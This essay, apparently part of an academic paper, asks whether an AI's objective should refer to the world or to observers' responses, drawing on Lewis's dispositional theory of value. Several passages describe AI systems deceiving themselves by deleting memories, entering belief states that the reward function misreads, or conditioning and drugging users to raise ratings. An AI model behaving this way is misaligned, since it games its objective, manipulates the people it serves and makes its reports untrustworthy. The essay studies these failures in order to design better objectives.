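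If a model has no reason to hide its beliefs, asking it is often enough to learn them. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred models' beliefs from many responses and compared them with a single stated probability. For the best models, the single answer had more than 90% of the predictive value of the inferred belief. For weaker models, the share was considerably lower.

These are good results for detecting concealment, but they barely test the difference between the two reporters. On an exam question with a known answer, what the model knows and what a well-informed person would conclude are usually the same, so a method that found only what the person would conclude would score just as well. A decisive test needs questions that people would get wrong even after looking carefully, and researchers need an independent way to learn the answers.

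### Does this only move the report inside the machine?

A sceptic can object that none of these designs defines the objective in terms of the world itself. In Hibbard's example, as he notes, the utility function refers to a variable in the agent's model, not to the switch in the environment. A belief that there is an apricot on the plate is an effect of the apricot, just as the image and the button press are. An agent whose goal is to hold that belief could achieve it by deceiving itself.

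The objection confuses using a belief to choose a plan with having that belief as a goal. Suppose a robot can fetch an apricot, with a 90% chance of success, or put a photograph of one in front of its own camera and delete its memory of doing so.

| Plan | Chance of an apricot, by the robot's present model | Confidence the robot expects to have later |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch an apricot | 0.90 | 0.90 on average |
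| Put up the photograph and remember it | 0 | 0 |
| Put up the photograph and delete the memory | 0 | 0.95 |

A robot that maximises the middle column fetches the fruit, while one that maximises the last column deletes its memory. As long as a robot remembers everything and reasons correctly, the two columns agree, because its average future confidence must equal its present estimate. They differ when the robot can damage its own memory or reasoning. Hibbard's agent evaluates complete histories with its present model, so it is like the robot that fetches the fruit. People also have to act on their beliefs, but a parent who wants a child to be safe would refuse a pill that only made them believe the child was safe.

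The objection is stronger against the methods for installing or checking such a goal. If designers train a system on a reporter's answers, or on a reward function that reads the system's beliefs, those readings are reports and whatever produces them is an observer. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent might enter belief states that the reward function misreads, which would be an internal version of the wax apricot. An observer inside the machine is closer to the information it needs, since the predictor may have registered tampering that no camera shows. But training that rewards good readings may teach the system to produce them in some other way, as Dingeto's method would if developers trained models against it.

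A model can also contain the wrong concept. If a robot's variable for "apricot" covers anything small, orange and fruit-shaped, the robot can pursue a state of the world and still deliver a wax apricot. It has reason to correct mistakes about what is on the plate, but not to correct its concept, because the wax apricot satisfies its objective as it represents it.

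## When the observer's response is itself the goal

For some goals, a person's response is part of the intended world state. A nurse who gives a patient morphine wants to change how the patient feels, a comedian wants the audience to be amused, and someone who asks a music service for an evening playlist wants to enjoy it. If the goal is instead to have an apricot on a plate, the observer's reaction matters only as evidence, because it doesn't affect whether the apricot is there.

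The patient's pain is then the world state, and the patient is also the observer who reports it. An anaesthetic works by changing the patient, and nobody would call that tampering, although drugging the apricot watcher would be tampering. So a designer who wants to relieve pain can't simply forbid changes to the observer.

A patient's report about pain can still be false. A patient who wants to go home may say the pain has gone when it hasn't. A drug that only paralysed the patient would stop every complaint without relieving the pain. Some sedatives prevent people from forming memories, so a patient may later report, honestly but wrongly, that a procedure did not hurt. Relieving pain is therefore a world-based objective, because changing only what the patient says does not meet it.

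### The rating, the enjoyment and the reason for it

Suppose a system chooses music for a listener, who rates each piece. The objective could be a high rating, the listener's enjoyment, or enjoyment for the right reason. A listener who praises a friend's song out of loyalty gives a high rating without enjoying the song. A drug that made every sound delightful would produce both high ratings and real enjoyment, but a listener who had asked for good music might feel cheated, because they would have enjoyed any noise just as much.

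Most people with a headache don't mind whether a tablet or a dark room makes it go away. The cause of the response matters more with jokes. If an audience enjoyed a terrible set only because of laughing gas, a comedian who wanted to be funny would not have succeeded.

The best-known argument for caring about more than experience comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagines a machine that can stimulate a person's brain to produce any experience they like. Someone connected to it would think they were writing a great novel or making a friend while they floated in a tank with electrodes on their head. Nozick expects most people to refuse to spend their lives in the machine. If only the experience mattered to them, they would have no reason to refuse, so he concludes that people also want to do certain things and to be a certain kind of person.

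People's reluctance to enter Nozick's experience machine may come partly from attachment to the life they already have. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along, many chose to stay. This weakens Nozick's argument about what makes a life go well. It gives a designer less reason to build an AI that aims only at the user's experience, because a person who asks for help making friends may still want real friends, whatever the origin of that preference.

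Music is a less clear case than friendship. Enjoying a friendship for the right reason seems to require a friend, but the sound of a string quartet may be all a listener needs to enjoy it for the right reason. They might happily accept a perfect simulation of the quartet, just as people already accept recordings. If they took the drug instead, their enjoyment would have no connection to how the music sounds.

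### Lewis's definition of value

Some listeners want music that is worth enjoying, which raises the question of what makes anything worth a favourable response. Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, a paper he first published in 1989, answers with a definition for things "of the appropriate category":

$$x \text{ is a value} \iff \text{we would be disposed, under ideal conditions, to value } x$$

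Lewis's definition of value has the same form as the dispositionalist's definition of green. He asks what valuing is, which category of things is appropriate, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and whether the equivalence holds necessarily.

Lewis holds that to value something is to desire to desire it. López de Sa, who defends a version of this theory, uses his own smoking as an example. He often wanted a cigarette but also wanted to stop wanting one, so he desired smoking without valuing it. By contrast, when he was torn between seeing a film and finishing a paper, he was content to have both desires and only wished he could satisfy them both. A listener who keeps replaying a jingle but wishes they could stop craving it likewise desires to hear it without valuing it.

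The appropriate category has to consist of things that people can desire. Nolan (2021) explains in *What Would Lewis Do?* that Lewis thought every desire could be understood as a desire about oneself. Someone who values courage may want to be courageous or to live in a world where courage is common. A system that serves a lover of live music would need to distinguish between a desire to hear it and a desire to live in a world where it is common, because funding a concert hall in another country might satisfy only the second.

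For Lewis, conditions are ideal when people have the fullest imaginative acquaintance with a thing that they can. To find out whether they value a life with demanding music in it, for example, they would have to imagine vividly what that life is like. Some critics would also require knowledge of all the relevant facts. López de Sa tends to side with Lewis because he thinks such knowledge helps people balance conflicting values but should not determine what those values are.

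López de Sa reads "we" as the people disposed to value things exactly as the speaker does on the matter at hand. Nolan notes that if few people share these dispositions, the speaker may be talking only about themselves.

Lewis writes that his theory does not quite imply that different things would have been values if people had been disposed to value different things, but that it comes "too close for comfort". Rigidifying the definition, so that it refers to people's actual dispositions, would block the implication. Lewis thought this made the worry harder to express but did not remove it, because people with other dispositions would use the word "value" just as we do and apply it to other things.

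López de Sa accepts the flexible reading. His example is a lie that he would value on reflection. If he had been stricter about honesty, he would not have valued it, and he thinks the lie would then not have been good. He acknowledges that people quite often claim not to share this intuition.

His argument against rigidified definitions concerns motivation. On Lewis's theory, if something is a value, and a person is one of "us" and in ideal conditions, then that person will value it. If they desire what they desire to desire, they will also desire it. If no other desire outweighs this one, and they are rational about means and ends, they will pursue it. The first step fails under a rigidified definition, because people whose dispositions had changed could be fully acquainted with a value and still not value it. The flexible definition preserves that step, but it would also let a system turn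 a jingle into a value by changing what its listeners desire to desire.

### Responses that a thing merits

Lewis does not argue for his theory from the resemblance to colour. Michael Smith, in his part of the original symposium, *Dispositional Theories of Value* by Smith, Lewis and Johnston, approves of Lewis's decision not to base the case on a tight analogy between values and secondary qualities.

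John McDowell drew the analogy in *Values and Secondary Qualities* (1985), but he insisted that while a tomato is red because it is disposed to look red to us, a valuable thing also merits the response it causes. Cuneo (2001), in *Are Moral Qualities Response‐dependent?*, summarises the proposal that moral qualities are dispositions to elicit merited responses in appropriate agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* makes the same distinction about love. To be lovable is to be someone it is fitting to love, not just someone people do or could love.

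A response can also be useful without being merited. If somebody offers a listener £100 to enjoy a dull song, the listener has a good reason to try, but the offer doesn't make the song any better.

An objective that aimed at merited enjoyment would have to rule out the drug. The designer can do this by changing the notes and checking whether the enjoyment changes. The drugged listener fails this test because they enjoy everything equally. But a listener can pass even if the music is worthless. For example, if the system plays one jingle alongside pleasant events hundreds of times, until the listener loves exactly that jingle, their enjoyment would fall if the notes changed.

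The designer could ask for more, such as enjoyment that survives close listening, comparison with other pieces, and argument with people who know the style. Such enjoyment is good evidence of merit, but it is still a response, and a sufficiently able system could condition people to give it too. The objective needs a standard for which features of a piece are good reasons to enjoy it, and facts about how listeners respond do not supply one by themselves. A designer might write down part of this standard and leave the rest to critics, but the critics would then be observers too, and the objective would partly depend on their reports.

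Merit also affects what a rigidified definition should hold fixed. McDowell (2006), in *Response to Dan López de Sa*, argues that "we as we are" has to include whatever capacities let people recognise value. People who lost those capacities would not be moved by good things, but this no more undermines the link between value and motivation than blindness undermines the existence of colours. He adds that our understanding of values is still developing, so the theory must not imply that we already have everything right.

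An objective built on this idea would preserve the listener's ability to hear what is good in music and let their verdicts change, which avoids locking in today's mistakes. The designer would still need a standard of merit to tell an improvement in that ability from a mere change of taste.

### Objections to response-dependent value

If a value is whatever "we" are disposed to value when fully acquainted with it, what counts as a value depends on who "we" are. People who are fully acquainted with the same thing may still value it differently, so if "we" means everybody, little or nothing may count as a value. If "we" means people like the speaker, a listener who calls a symphony good and another who denies it may not be disagreeing, because each is describing a different group's dispositions.

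*What Kind of Relativism is Right for You?* (Egan 2021) discusses views on which the correct thing to think can differ between people, or for one person over time, without anyone being systematically wrong. Egan favours a relativist form of dispositionalism, which is meant to ensure that people who disagree are still disagreeing about the same thing. McDowell resists relativism, arguing that a dispute that never ends can still have a right answer, because someone may be unable, through no fault of their own, to see the force of a sound argument.

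How far people would diverge is partly an empirical matter. Donald Davidson claimed that the values of enlightened people who fully understood one another would converge. Lillehammer argues in *Davidson on Value and Objectivity* that Davidson's reasoning supports this only for a limited range of comparatively basic values. That range plausibly includes relief from severe pain, but probably not a taste for string quartets. Such divergence hardly matters for a system that serves one listener at a time, but if a system chooses the music in a shared office, somebody has to decide whose dispositions count.

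Lillehammer (2000), in *Revisionary Dispositionalism and Practical Reason*, raises a deeper difficulty. His target is the view that people's responses in favourable circumstances are what give them reasons to pursue an end. He asks why those circumstances have any authority, when people also respond to things while drunk or half asleep. There seem to be three possible answers:

1. People in those circumstances are good at recognising ends that are worth pursuing anyway. Then the responses do not create the reasons.
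2. The circumstances simply have authority in their own right. Then at least one fact about what is rational does not depend on responses.
3. People would approve of the circumstances if they considered them in some further set of circumstances. Then the same question arises about the further set, and so on without end.

Making the further set identical to the first does not help, because someone who doubts the authority of fully informed people will not be reassured to hear that fully informed people approve of being fully informed.

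Colour does not have this problem. People can choose daylight and ordinary eyes as the standard because this lets most people use colour words accurately, and they can decide which things are red without deciding whether that purpose is good. With reasons, the choice of circumstances is supposed to settle which purposes are good, so people cannot base that choice on a purpose they already assume is good.

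Lillehammer directs the argument at philosophers who want to revise ordinary thinking about reasons, whereas Lewis analyses what "value" already means. Lewis could therefore reply that acquaintance matters because of what the word means. A designer cannot give this reply, because they are choosing an objective, not analysing a word. But a designer often has a purpose to start from, as with colour. If a listener wants a pleasant evening, the relevant circumstances are those of the evening. Lillehammer's problem becomes serious when the objective is meant to help discover what is worth wanting.

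A strict realist denies that value depends on responses at all. López de Sa cites David Brink, who holds that moral facts are true regardless of what anyone believes about right and wrong. The view is attractive in extreme cases. If a system altered everyone so that they wanted to want cruelty, even on full reflection, it seems that cruelty would still be bad. The flexible version of Lewis's theory has trouble accounting for this. The rigidified version implies it, but only because people happened to oppose cruelty before they were altered, and a realist rejects that reason.

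This leaves realists with a weaker link between knowing what is good and being motivated by it. Brink accepts that somebody could know what is morally good and be completely unmoved. López de Sa doesn't find this credible if the person is fully acquainted with the good thing and has a strong will.

The two sides also disagree about what explains people's dispositions to respond. A realist can say that people are disposed to enjoy a quartet because it is good. López de Sa, adapting an argument of Johnston's, holds that a flexible property cannot causally explain such a disposition, and that other features of the thing do. Even so, David Yates observes that a thing's disposition to cause responses in us is not obviously less real than the disposition of like charges to repel.

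If realism about music is true, so that a piece's quality doesn't depend on how listeners respond, then a listener's enjoyment is only evidence of that quality, much as the watcher's view is evidence of an apricot. A designer who wants good music then has to find a way to specify the quality itself as the objective, rather than the enjoyment. The objective is the same whether or not realism is true for the patient with a headache, or for a listener who asked only for something they would enjoy.

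### Changing the listener

A system could meet the objectives either by choosing better music or by changing the listener. The table covers the case where the jingle is worthless, the quartet is good, and each intervention works.

| What the system does | High rating | Enjoyment | Enjoyment that depends on the notes | Merited enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays the listener to praise the jingle | Yes | No | No | No |
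| Gives the listener a drug that makes all sounds pleasant | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Conditions the listener to love the jingle | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Teaches the listener to follow the quartet | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last column does not always give the right objective. For example, a dental patient may welcome the drug and not care whether the music deserves their attention.

Lewis's definition suggests another objective: to play music that the listener would, on full acquaintance, want to want. If the objective follows the listener's dispositions as they change, conditioning can meet it by making the listener both love the jingle and be pleased to love it. If the designer ties the objective to the listener's dispositions on the day of the request, conditioning doesn't help, because the original listener would still have wished to be free of the jingle.

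Lessons can pass even on the rigidified version, because a listener who finds the quartet dull today might want to become someone who enjoys it if they could vividly imagine following it. The case is harder when the listener cannot imagine this until the lessons have changed how they hear. The lessons might then be acquainting the same listener with the quartet, or producing a new listener who is easier to please with quartets. Asking the listener for consent beforehand would make the lessons more legitimate, but it would not settle which of these had happened.
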